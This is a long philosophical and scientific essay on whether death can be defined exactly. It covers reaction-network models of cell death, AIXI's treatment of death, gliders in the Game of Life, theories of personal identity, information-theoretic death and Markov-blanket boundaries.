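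The rate of a single reaction is the product of three factors, u·f(x)·p(x). The enzyme activity u is zero or more and f(x) is always positive, so the direction of the reaction depends on the sign of p(x), which is determined by the concentrations. More enzyme activity can make the reaction run faster but can't reverse it.

To apply the definition, one first chooses a set X of representative living states, such as those in which a bacterium grows steadily. The controllable set C(X) contains every state from which some schedule of adjustments eventually leads to X. The dead set D(X) contains all other states. The boundary between the two sets is named after the Sanzu River, which separates the living from the afterlife in Japanese Buddhist tradition.

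A dormant spore is alive when growth is the reference, because it can start growing again. The theory does not distinguish dying from dead, so a cell in the dead set may still have an active metabolism, though most people would call it dying. The theory also sets no time limit, so a cell that needs a million years to recover is alive. Himeoka and colleagues compare this to the plating assay, a laboratory test in which cells count as alive if they form a colony on a plate of agar within a set time. In their version, the agar never dries out, and the cell always makes the right adjustment if there is one.

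### A toy metabolism with two endings

The worked example is a very simplified model of how cells get energy from sugar. Cells power chemical work by converting a molecule called ATP into ADP. In the model, taking in one molecule of nutrient uses one ATP, and converting it into an intermediate product uses another. Processing that product then yields three ATP, a net gain of one per nutrient molecule. If the cell releases the nutrient unconverted, it only recovers the ATP it used to take it in.

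With the enzyme activities held constant, the model settles into one of two steady states, called attractors. In the active attractor, the cell takes in nutrient and produces more ATP than it uses. In the inactive attractor, the ATP has almost run out, so the cell cannot carry out the second ATP-consuming step, which it needs for a net gain. Nearly all the nutrient leaks out again, and the reaction that should yield three ATP runs backwards and consumes them.

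The inactive attractor is not necessarily dead just because it is stable, since a cell stuck there under one setting of its enzymes might escape under another. Himeoka and colleagues chose the active attractor as the living state to be regained and searched for a way back to it. An exact search would take too much computation, so they checked the direction of the reactions only at certain points along each route. This shortcut can accept a route that is actually blocked, but it doesn't miss a real one within the number of reversals of reaction direction that the search allows. They allowed up to four reversals and found no route from the inactive attractor, so none exists within that limit.

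According to a footnote in the paper, the dead set is non-empty only because enzyme activities cannot be negative. If they could be, the cell could get from any state to any other. Setting one activity to about −0.08 would make the inactive attractor unstable and revive the cell. That enzyme controls a reaction that drains away the intermediate product, each molecule of which is worth three ATP. With a negative activity, the reaction would run backwards and supply the product without using up any of the cell's resources. No real enzyme can do this, so the restriction comes from chemistry and does not depend on anyone's preferences.

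The list of permitted adjustments, u, is less well founded, because somebody has to decide what goes into it. The theory allows changes in enzyme activity and, more generally, in the chemicals outside the cell. It doesn't allow an experimenter to replace the cell's depleted contents with those of an active cell, although that would revive it. Doctors have the same difficulty with the word "irreversible", because what they can reverse depends on the equipment they have.

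### Choosing the living states

Someone must also decide which states count as living and therefore belong in X. Himeoka and colleagues state that their framework does not specify this, and they expect the information to come from experiments and observation.

Much depends on the choice of representative living state. The same paper maps which of a sample of states can reach which others. On that map, every state can reach the group containing the inactive attractor, and no state in that group can leave it. If the inactive attractor were chosen as the representative living state, the calculation would still work, but C(X) would include every state on the map and nothing would be dead. The thriving cell would count as alive only because it can always run out of ATP.

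Himeoka and colleagues reject this choice because people commonly believe that only some states allow a return to life and that anything alive can die. If so, the living states must lie outside the group that nothing can leave. If they must also be stable under constant enzyme activities, only the group containing the active attractor remains. Some very general beliefs about death therefore pick out the right state without anyone having to specify it directly. But the beliefs are still an input, and in a more complicated model several groups might satisfy them.

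They also prove that many different choices of states give the same dead set. Two states that can each reach the other have the same controllable set, so a modeller who chooses a single growing state will get the same dead set as one who chooses that state and thousands of others, provided they can all reach one another.

### A theorem on which no cell is dead

Two years later some of the same researchers proved a result that threatens the definition. A state is locally stabilisable if, after any small disturbance, the cell can return to it through some adjustment of its enzymes. Living states presumably have this property, since organisms suffer small disturbances all the time. *Local stabilizability implies global controllability in catalytically-controlled reaction systems* (Himeoka, Horiguchi and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under standard reaction kinetics, a cell can reach any such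 state from every other state with the same conserved totals, such as ATP plus ADP. Every state can therefore return to a living one, so the dead set is empty. The researchers accept this consequence and write that death is "impossible" in such models.

In "standard" kinetics, a reaction's speed depends on concentrations according to the number of molecules taking part. If a reaction uses three molecules of ADP, its forward speed is proportional to the cube of the ADP concentration.

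The proof gives a route back to life in three stages. The target state lies in a region where the reactions, in combination, can push the cell in any direction. First, the controller switches off all but a chosen few reactions. These run down to chemical equilibrium, as they would in a sealed flask, and reach the same equilibrium from any starting point. Many people would consider equilibrium the most thoroughly dead state a cell can be in. This equilibrium is at a corner of the target region. Second, the controller switches the other reactions on slightly, which moves the cell just inside the region. Third, it steers the cell from there to the target.

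A toy model shows how much the assumption about kinetics matters. Taking in a substrate consumes n molecules of ATP, secreting it produces n + 1, and a third reaction converts between ATP and ADP. The model uses n = 2, so uptake consumes two ATP and secretion produces three. A second parameter, m, sets how steeply the secretion rate depends on ATP and ADP. Because secretion involves three molecules of each, the standard value is m = 3.

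With the exponent m set to 3, the three-stage route worked. The controller kept the secreting reaction off until time 100, then switched everything on, and from time 150 guided the cell to a target where ATP made up 60% of its combined ATP and ADP. With m = 1 and the same target, the first stage failed because the concentrations ran down towards zero instead of settling at the equilibrium. Some starting states passed through the target region on the way down, where the controller could catch them, but others missed it. A separate search, which allowed any schedule of enzyme activities and up to six reversals, found starting states with no route to the target, so the model contains death with m = 1 but not with m = 3.

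The toy metabolism of 2024 departs from standard kinetics in the same way. Its highest-yield reaction uses three molecules of ADP, but the model makes the forward rate proportional to the ADP concentration, not to its cube. With the cube, the theorem should apply, and the inactive cell could become active again. So the cell's death depended on the choice of rate law as well as on the fact that enzyme activity can't be negative.

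One of the two explanations Himeoka and colleagues offer for the missing deaths is that standard kinetics treats molecules like those of an ideal gas, whereas the inside of a cell is crowded. Some published models of metabolism use non-standard rates because they fit experiments better, so m = 1 is more than a mathematical convenience.

The theory also assumes a controller that can measure every concentration and adjust any enzyme without using energy or materials. Real cells have to build their enzymes from amino acids and ATP, which their own metabolism must supply, so a cell with no ATP cannot build the enzymes it would need to make more.

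The second explanation seems more important than any exponent would suggest, because it would keep a depleted cell stuck even under standard kinetics.

But it also changes the definition, so that a cell counts as dead if it cannot recover on its own, even when an outside adjustment could bring it back. A patient in cardiac arrest cannot restart his own heart, so an analogous definition for people would count him as dead although a defibrillator might still revive him. To avoid that, a modeller would have to specify which kinds of outside help count.

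### The missing probability

A very different definition comes from the theory of AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives a percept consisting of an observation and a numerical reward. It predicts percepts by combining all computable hypotheses about its environment, giving more weight to simpler ones, and chooses actions to maximise expected total reward. Nobody could build AIXI, because no computer can carry out the calculation exactly.

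Some of the hypotheses AIXI uses to predict its percepts predict only a finite series of them and then nothing, so the probabilities it assigns to its possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies, because an agent that receives no percept can take no further action.

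Suppose an action can lead to two percepts, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.3 and rewards 0.8 and 0.4. The probabilities add up to 0.9, so the probability of death is 0.1. If we ignore all later steps, the expected reward is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.60. The missing 0.1 adds nothing to the sum, which is the same as giving death a reward of 0. The table compares this action with one that leads to certain death.

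| Rewards | Value of the risky action | Value of certain death |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Both lowered by 1 | −0.30 | 0 |
| Both lowered by 1, and death's reward also lowered to −1 | −0.40 | −1 |

In the first row the agent prefers the risky action, and in the second it prefers death. Lowering every reward by the same amount does not normally change a learning agent's behavior, as the third row illustrates. It does in the second row because death's implicit reward stays at 0 while the other rewards fall.

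Martin and colleagues prove that, for any agent that knows its environment, missing probability has exactly the same effect on the agent's choices as a permanent state with reward 0. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids certain death whenever it has an option worth more than 0. If rewards are always negative, it chooses certain death whenever an action leads to it. So the definition gives an exact probability of death, but how bad death is for the agent depends on where the designer sets zero on the reward scale.

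They also prove that AIXI, which has to learn about its environment, becomes overconfident about surviving. For the same two percepts, suppose a risky hypothesis gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, and a safe one scales them up to 0.67 and 0.33. Each time the agent survives, the odds of the risky hypothesis against the safe one are multiplied by 0.9. If the odds started even, after 20 steps they are about 8 to 1 in favour of the safe hypothesis. In the long run, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step goes to zero, whatever the true chance is, because the agent can't learn from the one event that would correct the estimate. It can still go on believing that jumping off a cliff would kill it if it has never gone near one. In Bernat's terms, death is clearly defined here, but the test for it is very bad.

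The equations also don't require the missing probability to be interpreted as death. Hutter himself has since questioned that interpretation in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025), which argues that it is just as natural to treat the missing probability as total ignorance about what comes next. The 0.1 in the example would then represent the agent's ignorance rather than its chance of dying.

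Even on the first interpretation, the definition covers only the agent's own death. A hospital system would have to recognise patients' deaths, so someone would need to specify what counts as a percept for a patient. If percepts are conscious experiences, a patient who has permanently lost consciousness is dead, as on the higher-brain standard. If percepts include any signal that produces a response, a patient with a working spinal reflex may be alive.

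### The death of a glider

A clear example comes from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. A glider is a small pattern that repeats every four steps, shifted one cell diagonally, so it appears to move across the grid.

Randall Beer (2014), in *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, went through all 512 ways of filling a three-by-three block and found 16 that are gliders. They are all rotations or mirror images of two basic shapes. He then worked out what each possible arrangement of the 24 cells immediately around a glider would do to it. Of the 16,777,216 arrangements, 16,683,428 destroy it in either shape, or more than 99%. (This counts every arrangement equally, and most of them are very crowded. In empty space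 a glider carries on for ever.)

Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul (2024), in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, derived the boundary between life and death for a glider, a moving pattern in Conway's Game of Life, from the glider's own organisation. Modellers usually impose such a boundary from outside, for instance by declaring a model cell dead when some chemical falls below a chosen level. Beer and colleagues traced how each part of the glider depends on the others from one step to the next, and worked out which surroundings break the pattern. They considered a region of 78 grid cells, which has 2⁷⁸ possible arrangements. About 1.4 × 10¹⁷ of these have a glider in the middle, and the glider survives the next step in about 0.13% of those, whereas doctors have no comparable way to calculate which conditions a patient would survive.

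Beer still had to decide what a glider is. People normally use the word for the cells that are on, but he includes the ring of off cells next to them, because the pattern can't reproduce itself without that ring. The rules of the game justify this choice. His treatment of destruction is harder to justify from the rules. In the 2014 paper, a destroyed glider stays destroyed by definition. But debris on the grid can form a glider again, and the rules don't determine whether that is the old glider or a new one.

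Beer and colleagues count any disruption of a glider as its end. They acknowledge that the boundary would move if a glider that re-formed immediately counted as having survived, and that their result is therefore "still partially observer dependent". They also say it is not yet clear how to extend the method to continuous systems. The glider is about as favourable a case as anyone could construct, yet complete knowledge of the grid does not settle whether a glider that re-forms immediately has survived.

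### From gliders and cells to people

The exact definition of a glider's death doesn't imply that human death has one, even though people are physical systems too. The glider's definition depends on the rules of the game and a complete list of the patterns that count as a glider. Physics may provide something like the rules for a human body, but it doesn't provide a list of the physical states that count as a living person. A glider returns to exactly the same shape every four steps, whereas a person grows, ages and replaces most of their cells, so whoever wrote the list would have to decide which changes a person can survive.

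The conclusion is still true in a weak sense, because D(X) is an exact definition of human death for any precise set of living human states and any precise set of permitted treatments. But this allows far too many definitions. If one modeller counts all states in which blood is circulating as living, and another counts all states in which the person is conscious, then a patient in a permanent vegetative state who breathes unaided is alive under the first definition and dead under the second.

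The proof that many choices of X are equivalent applies to states that can each be reached from the other, and the choices it covers are mostly ones that nobody disputed. It doesn't help here because a conscious person can fall into a permanent vegetative state but cannot come back.

A defender can reply that choosing reference states is ordinary scientific modelling. Temperature is real even though Celsius had to choose reference points for his thermometer. Microbiologists chose colony growth as their sign of life, and few people would call the plating assay a value judgement. Himeoka and colleagues add that if the dead set turns out to contain states that are obviously living by other criteria, the modeller can correct the choice by adding them to the reference set X and computing again.

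This is a good reply for bacteria. Everyone agrees that growing cells are alive, and the theory uses that to classify dormant spores, whose status is less obvious. The comparison with temperature is weaker. Two thermometers with different scales always agree about which of two objects is hotter, and a formula converts one reading into the other, whereas two choices of X can disagree about whether a patient is dead, and no conversion formula can reconcile them.

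For people, an equally uncontroversial starting point might be to let X contain only healthy, conscious adults and to permit only the treatments that hospitals have now. People who are asleep or under anaesthetic then count as alive, as they should, and so does a swimmer whom a lifeguard can still revive. But a man with advanced dementia counts as dead, because he cannot return to health. He is obviously living, so the modeller adds states like his to X. The patient in the permanent vegetative state has no such obvious classification. Most people would say that she is alive, but a supporter of the higher-brain standard would not, and the procedure for correcting X gives the modeller no way to decide between them.

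If "irreversible" also took future treatments into account, the man with dementia might no longer count as dead, even with X unchanged. But by that standard, hospitals probably declare people dead too early.

Himeoka and colleagues leave open the choice of X, the set of states counted as living, but there may still be a correct choice for human beings. Biologists might find that living human bodies share some property that everyone has good reason to treat as the boundary between life and death. They couldn't discover this from the equations alone, because the equations can only be used to identify dead states once somebody has identified the living ones.

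## A person as a continuing process

Even a correct choice of X would not fully define a person's death, because death happens to a particular person. Suppose a patient wakes from a long coma with none of her old memories, skills or affections, and with those of a stranger instead. The adult in the bed is conscious, so the body never entered the dead set. But whether the patient has died depends on whether this woman is the patient, and a list of living states doesn't contain that information. A definition of a person's death therefore also needs a persistence condition, which states how a later being must be related to an earlier person to be that person.

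*Personal Identity*, Eric Olson's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes the question of what it takes for a person to continue existing from similar-sounding questions. When people say that a stroke made someone "a different person", they mean that her character changed, which assumes that she still exists. Fingerprints are good evidence of who somebody is, but they don't define it, because a person could survive without fingers.

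A definition of death needs a rule for when a person still exists, and that rule has to cover anything a person might become, including a patient who will never think again. Philosophers often ask what makes a person at one time and a person at another time the same person, but that question is too narrow for this purpose. John Locke defined a person as a thinking being that can consider itself as the same thing at different times. By his definition, a patient in a permanent vegetative state is not a person, so a rule that relates only persons to persons can't determine whether she still exists.

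### The organism and the mind

Olson's own view is animalism, which holds that each of us is a human organism and exists for as long as that organism does, regardless of memory or character. Animalism fits the common belief that everyone was once a foetus, even though a 12-week foetus has no psychology for an adult to inherit. It also fits people's judgements about who has survived or died in every actual case.

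The usual objection to animalism involves a brain transplant. If surgeons moved Anna's brain into Beth's empty skull, the patient who woke up would remember Anna's life and be convinced that she was Anna. Animalism implies that she is Beth with a new brain, and that Anna stayed behind with an empty head. Animalists generally admit that this is hard to believe. One reply involves a patient whose tumour will kill her unless she receives a donor's brain, in which case she would lose all her memories and plans. It is not obvious that she couldn't survive that operation, and if she could, a person need not go wherever her brain goes. This weakens the objection somewhat, but it shows only that animalism is not obviously false, which is little support for a theory.

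According to animalism, a person dies when her organism does, so defining death remains mostly a medical problem. Doctors disagree about whether a ventilated body without brain function is still an organism.

Most philosophers who have written on the subject since the early twentieth century prefer some version of psychological continuity. The oldest version, often attributed to Locke, is that a past person is you if you can remember her experiences. This rule fails when a student pays a library fine, a lawyer later remembers paying it, and an old woman remembers the lawyer's career but nothing of her youth. By the rule, the student is the lawyer and the lawyer is the old woman, but the old woman is not the student. That is impossible because identity, unlike memory, is transitive (if x is y and y is z, then x is z).

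The rule also fails for dreamless sleep. Nobody remembers it, so the rule implies that the person asleep in your bed last night was someone else. Later versions replace memory with causal dependence. Your beliefs this morning exist largely because you had them while you slept, and that is enough to connect you with the sleeper.

Olson raises a stranger problem for psychological accounts. If Anna would go with her transplanted brain while the organism stayed behind, then Anna is not the organism. Yet before any transplant, the organism has the same working brain as Anna and apparently thinks the same thoughts. There would then be two thinkers in the same place, and it is unclear how Anna could know which one she was. The most common defence is that organisms don't think, but it is hard to explain why they wouldn't.

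Robert Nozick's 1981 closest-continuer account allows physical and mental continuity to count together. A later being is you if it continues you closely enough and more closely than anything else does at the time. Someone applying the account must therefore supply a measure of closeness.

### The continuity calculation

Let c(s, t) be the share of the psychological links at stage s of a life that still hold at a later stage t. Suppose each decade preserves 0.8 of the remaining links, lost links never return, and two stages belong to one person if c is at least 0.5. (These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured such shares.)

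A woman at 20 and at 50 passes the test, because three decades preserve 0.8³, or 0.512, of the links. She also passes between 50 and 60, with 0.8, but fails between 20 and 60, because four decades preserve only 0.41. By this test, she is the same person at 20 and 50, and at 50 and 60, but not at 20 and 60, which is the same problem as in the example of the student and the old woman.

Lowering the threshold only postpones the failure. A threshold of 0.1 would cover almost every human life, since stages ten decades apart pass (0.107) and stages eleven decades apart fail (0.086). But a patient who lost 89% of her links in a single night would also pass.

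The better repair is to count two stages as the same person if a series of intermediate stages connects them and each step meets the threshold. *The Terminus of the Self* (More, 1994) takes this approach from Derek Parfit, the philosopher who did most to develop it. Max More was writing as an advocate of cryonics (freezing people after legal death in the hope that future medicine can revive them). Parfit required at least half the usual number of links to persist over each day, though he regarded the figure as arbitrary. Under this rule, the woman of 60 is the same person as the woman of 20, because every day in between meets the threshold.

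However, whether a chain holds depends on how fast the links are lost. More describes Jones, who loses nearly all his psychological links in a car accident, and Smith, who declines to the same condition over years because of a brain tumour. He concludes that Jones has died and a new individual now lives in his body, while Smith is still alive. The verdict on Smith seems right. But suppose an infection destroys 40% of a patient's remaining links every day for a week. Each day preserves 0.6, so the chain holds, although only 0.6⁷, or about 3%, is left. The rule would count her as dead if the same damage took an hour, or if it compared weeks instead of days. Someone has to choose the interval as well as the threshold, and a system that counted deaths this way could avoid recording one by slowing the damage down.

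Chaining also lets one person continue as two. Surgeons sometimes remove one cerebral hemisphere to treat severe epilepsy, and the patient survives. Suppose they instead transplanted each of a patient's hemispheres into a different empty head. Chains of links would run from her to both recipients, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Lefty and Righty. If continuity were identity, she would be both Lefty and Righty, so Lefty would be Righty, even though they are two people.

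David Lewis held that there were two people all along, sharing one body until the operation. This preserves the logic of identity, but it makes the number of people before the operation depend on what the surgeons did later. The more common solution is a non-branching rule, which treats continuity as identity only when exactly one later person is continuous with the original. Under this rule, the patient ceases to exist if both halves survive, although she would have lived if the surgeons had destroyed one.

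### The accounts applied to cases

In deep hypothermic arrest, surgeons cool a patient to around 20°C and stop her circulation to operate on a major artery. Her brain has no measurable electrical activity until they warm her up. In gradual replacement, doctors swap every cell of the body, one at a time, for an electronic part that does the same job. A teleporter scans a traveller, destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere out of new material. A duplicator builds one or more such bodies and may leave the original intact.

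| Case | Living organism | Psychological continuity, non-branching | Closest continuer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamless sleep | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Deep hypothermic arrest | Survives, if an organism's life can pause | Survives, if memories stored in an inactive brain count | Survives |
| Gradual replacement | Ceases to exist, at no clear moment | Survives, if the parts carry the links in the right way | Survives, if function matters more than material |
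| Teleportation | Dies | Survives, if copying is the right kind of cause | Survives, if the copy is close enough |
| Duplication, original unharmed | Survives as the original | Ceases to exist, if copying is the right kind of cause | Survives as the original |
| Duplication, original destroyed, two copies | Dies | Ceases to exist | Ceases to exist, because the copies tie |

The accounts agree, with small provisos, about the two cases that actually occur, but differ about the ones nobody has carried out. This is Carnap's "horse or unicorn" problem. The agreement also weakens Olson's argument from actual cases, because those cases fit the other accounts about equally well.

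In the duplication cases, the non-branching rule gives the least believable result in the table, since a patient would cease to exist if a machine in the next room copied her, even though nothing had touched her. (Defenders can avoid this by denying that a person can survive as a copy, as Peter Unger did and Sydney Shoemaker did not, but then nobody survives teleportation either.) The closest-continuer account gives a sensible result when the original is unharmed. But it makes a teleported traveller's survival depend on whether a second machine, perhaps in another city, also produced a copy, so a doctor could not tell whether the traveller was alive by examining the first copy, however thoroughly.

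Even the people involved could not always tell who is the original. Olson imagines a duplicator with two indistinguishable boxes. Two people wake up with the same apparent memories, and both think, for the same reasons, that they are the original. No brain scan would distinguish them, because they differ only in their history, whereas the two organ donors at 12:25 differed in what the people around them were about to do. A machine applying any of these accounts would therefore need records of each person's history as well as sensors.

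### Information-theoretic death

A patient's mind is inactive during deep hypothermic arrest, but she still has her memories when she wakes up, so the structure of her brain must have preserved them. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist and supporter of cryonics, based a definition of death on this idea. Under his definition, a person is dead when the structures that encode memory and personality are so damaged that no technology could recover them, even in principle.

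More explains the idea with a car. A car with a loose wire is "dead" in that it doesn't run, but a crushed car is dead in that nobody can ever restore it. He calls a person in the first condition "deanimate", a category between alive and dead. It covers frozen people, and even people who exist only as a stored scan of their brains, since someone could in theory build a new brain from the data. More holds that a person rebuilt in this way would be the same person, so he accepts the psychological answer to the teleportation case. An animalist would say that the person is dead and the scan is only a record of them.

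The neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston gives a recent version in *What Is Death?*, an excerpt from his book *The Future Loves You*. He objects to definitions of death that depend on the equipment available. He suggests that calling a patient dead because no suitable machine is nearby is like calling good food spoiled because there is no refrigerator. He asks instead how badly a body must decay before no technology could restore the person to health.

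His evidence is a timeline of what happens after the heart stops. The person loses consciousness after about fifteen seconds. After about ninety seconds, the neurons run out of energy and can't transmit signals. Somewhere between five and twenty minutes, doctors probably can no longer restore consciousness with current medicine. But the synapses, the connections between neurons that are thought to store memories, remain identifiable under a microscope for at least four hours, and often for most of a day. The brain's structure therefore doesn't change in any definitive way at the moment when doctors can no longer help.

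This is good evidence that the medical limit is not structural, but weaker evidence that the person is still recoverable, because a synapse can look intact after losing molecular detail that matters. Zeleznikow-Johnston acknowledges this and adds that the information could equally well outlast the visible structure.

The phrase "in principle" is unclear. Most physicists think that the basic physical laws never destroy information, so a complete enough description of the smoke from a cremation would determine what the brain had been like. If that counted as recovery, nobody would die. More's definition avoids this by counting only technology that is empirically possible. That is reasonable, but nobody knows what technology is empirically possible. The definition may therefore be objective and still not help a doctor decide whether a patient whose heart stopped ten hours ago is dead.

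It is also unclear which information counts. More's list includes memories, intentions, dispositions, abilities and values. He asks whether memories matter more than skills but doesn't claim to know. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a brain injury leaves a patient with 20% of her memories and 90% of her character. If the two count equally, she retains 0.55 of what makes her who she is, which is above a survival threshold of 0.5, so she is still alive. If memory has a weight of 0.7 and character 0.3, she retains 0.41 and is dead. Better scanners would measure the 20% and the 90% more precisely, but they would not determine the weights.

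More's answer is that this is partly a matter of decision and linguistic convention. He says that a badly damaged patient has partly died, and expects the law to draw a line that is arbitrary within broad limits. Elsewhere he wants patients to choose whether to enter preservation, since they will disagree about how likely revival is and how appealing it would be. But a patient's preference can settle what doctors should do with her brain, not whether she is dead. Otherwise, if two people had identical brains in identical condition, one could be alive and the other dead because they had signed different forms.

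A machine could satisfy this definition in a way almost nobody would want. If it scanned every patient and stored the files for ever, no information would be lost and nobody would be dead in More's strict sense. More would call these people "permanently" dead, because nobody will ever revive them. That verdict is sensible, but it depends on what people will do, and the strict definition was supposed to remove that dependence.

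### Marking off a person by an information boundary

Some alignment researchers have tried to mark off a person using only probabilities, without mentioning memory or biology. They use a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside. Given the state of the blanket, knowing about the outside provides no further information about the inside. For example, light in a room affects a person's brain through her eyes.

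Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, divides the state of the world into the inside of a living system (V), a passive boundary through which it perceives (P), an active boundary through which it acts (A), and the environment (E). At each time step, the leakage inward, or infiltration, is

I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)

where V′ and A′ are the inside and the active boundary one step later. I is mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another, and the bar means "given that we already know". Suppose a hidden electrode makes one of a woman's neurons fire or not according to coin tosses in the next room. Her present state and senses give no hint of the coin, but the coin determines what the neuron does next, so each toss adds one bit of infiltration. If the same coin landed in front of her eyes, P would already contain the result and the infiltration would be zero.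 Exfiltration measures leakage the other way, such as someone reading her mind without going through her words or actions.

A living system must also act to keep itself going. Critch represents this with a decision rule that predicts the system's next inside state and action from V, A and P, but not from the environment. The system survives while the rule remains an approximately valid description of it. This comes close to defining death as the point at which the rule stops fitting. But fit is a matter of degree, so a modeller would have to set a limit on the error. A reader raised the same difficulty in the comments on Critch's post, asking how to treat someone who loses agency gradually over years.

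The formalism applies to more than persons. *The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) uses blankets to describe living things from single cells to human beings, and argues that every living system has one. *An Active Inference Account of Touch and Verbal Communication in Therapy* extends the idea to organs, organisations and nations. Critch's examples of boundaries include a cell membrane, a garden fence and a national border. Requiring the system to maintain itself presumably excludes the fence, but not a cell or a company that replaces staff who leave. A machine told to prevent the loss of such systems would therefore have to try to prevent bankruptcies and the death of skin cells.

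Several Markov blankets also fit the same patient. One surrounds the whole body, and Alan Shewmon's cases suggest that it can outlast brain death. Another surrounds only the processes that produce thought and disappears when they stop. Choosing between these blankets means choosing between the rival medical standards, and the mathematics works equally well with either.

These objections are less serious for people who use the idea to define harm. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* defines boundary violations as "infiltration across human Markov blankets". This definition allows other things to have Markov blankets too, but it requires a way to find the human ones. The post only suggests that an AI system might discover them from the causal structure of the world.

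In *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, Demski (2023) argued that this could not work for anything that moves unpredictably. If a model of the world assigns a variable to every small region of space, and a grasshopper may jump left or right, no fixed set of regions contains the grasshopper and nothing else. A modeller could give the grasshopper its own variable, but would have to identify it first. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that a blanket need not be a fixed set of regions, because any variable will do if the inside and the outside are independent once its value is known. Demski accepted that he had assumed too much, and gave the temperature of the skin, wherever the skin is, as an example of such a variable. But he noted that such variables may not fit neatly into a causal model, which Critch's distinction between perception and action seems to require.

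Later work has made some progress with movement. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) describes an algorithm that labels small elements as interior, boundary or environment and changes the labels over time, so it can follow an object that travels or exchanges matter with its surroundings, as a body does when it replaces its cells. The published demonstrations use simple systems, however, and people are much harder. *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (Zarncke, 2025) grouped the variables of simulated agents by mutual information and tested each group for a blanket. Agents that interacted or shared resources quickly merged into one, and solar panels in different places that responded identically to the sun also counted as a single agent. By the same reasoning, a nurse and her patient might count as one person, and so might two duplicates who woke in identical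 boxes and behaved identically. Zarncke says the method does not yet find agents in real-world data. Better algorithms may separate the nurse from the patient, but someone would still have to specify that the patient's survival matters, rather than her liver's or the hospital's.

### Whether there is always an answer

Parfit thought that some questions about survival are empty. Suppose a club stops meeting, and years later a few of its members start one with the same name and rules. Someone who knows all this and still asks whether it is the same club is not missing any fact. Parfit held that persons are like clubs in this respect. Once we know which body and which psychological links continue after teleportation, there is nothing further to discover about whether the traveller survived.

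This is much harder to accept about oneself than about a club. Suppose somebody will torture the person who steps out of the teleporter. It seems to the traveller that she either will or won't feel the pain, and being told that the question is empty does not help her decide how frightened to be. This is probably the best objection to Parfit's view. But imagine a series of machines, each of which replaces 1% more of the traveller's links with a stranger's. If there is always a definite answer, somewhere in the series a single percentage point makes the difference between feeling all the pain and feeling none. That is also very hard to believe, and Parfit's view avoids it. He concluded that we should care about the links themselves rather than identity.

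Trenton Merricks, by contrast, thinks that people persist but that their persistence has no informative necessary and sufficient conditions. He takes physical and psychological continuity to be only evidence of survival. If he is right, every question about whether a patient has died could have a true answer even though nobody could ever write a rule that settles them all. Critics can fairly ask how continuity could be evidence of survival if survival need not consist in continuity.

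Conventionalists hold that when the facts about links and bodies don't settle whether a person survives, people's practices do. On this view, if everyone came to treat teleportation as travel, travellers would survive it. An obvious objection is that other people's agreement can't help a traveller whose experience stops in the scanner. A conventionalist can answer that the physical events are the same under either convention, and that the convention only determines which of several continuing things the word "I" refers to. This answer makes the view consistent, but it also makes the convention seem a poor reason to get into the scanner.

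Marya Schechtman gives social life a larger role. *Personal identity* (Schechtman, 2011) describes narrative views, on which the story of a life unifies a person, and notes that bioethical disputes have led philosophers to examine how identity relates to practical judgements. On her later account, how others treat a person is part of what constitutes that person's life. Parents name a baby and talk to her long before she can answer, and a family keeps visiting a grandmother who no longer recognises them. Schechtman holds that such treatment helps to make the baby and the grandmother stages of a single person's life. This explains why the man with advanced dementia is obviously still someone, which is hard to explain with a psychological threshold.

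But societies have also refused to treat some people as people. If treatment partly constitutes a person's life, a slave-owning society might seem able to make someone no longer a person by treating her badly enough. Schechtman's defenders can say that personhood depends on the general form of life that humans share, not on how one individual is treated. The slave then remains a person, but this reply makes the case of Jahi McMath less clear, whose family treated her as a living daughter after her doctors had declared her dead.

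Gurba (2023) reports in *Can Views on Personal Identity Be Neutral about Ethics?* that Olson and David Shoemaker argue that whether someone is numerically the same individual is irrelevant to practical matters such as moral responsibility and concern for one's own future. Gurba disagrees, and thinks that any account of identity has ethical implications. If Olson and Shoemaker are right, the persistence of an organism could be a plain biological fact, and a machine that tracked it perfectly could keep all its patients alive as organisms while they lost everything they had wanted to survive for.

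## Natural categories and categories drawn by values

People's reasons for wanting to survive may also determine where they draw the line between living and dead. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for this in 2008. He thought some categories are natural, because anyone who predicts the world well has to draw them. He called a category unnatural if its boundary depends sensitively on the values of whoever draws it. He thought death was an unnatural category in difficult cases, and concluded that a machine could learn the word from examples and still misapply it.

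### Two poisons and a paperclip

To find out which of hemlock, cyanide and carrots are poisonous, someone has to learn what each does to a human body, because their appearance doesn't show it. Roughly, a substance is a fatal poison if giving it to a person puts them into a state we classify as dead, so the term "fatal poison" is only as clear as the term "dead".

Yudkowsky compares two imaginary poisons. One destroys a kidney. The other kills nearly every neuron in the brain but spares enough of the brainstem to keep the victim breathing while a hospital feeds him. He expects people to call the kidney poison dangerous and the brain poison fatal, although each destroys an organ. He thinks people make this distinction because they care much more about brains than kidneys, and that nobody needs it to predict anything.

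He then turns to Terri Schiavo, an American woman in a vegetative state who died in 2005 after a long court fight over her feeding tube. Experiments could show whether she had human DNA or could solve a maths problem, but they couldn't show whether she was still a person until people had agreed which of these facts mattered. A machine that learned the category from examples might learn a rule that fitted them all but classified a patient like her differently from how its teachers would.

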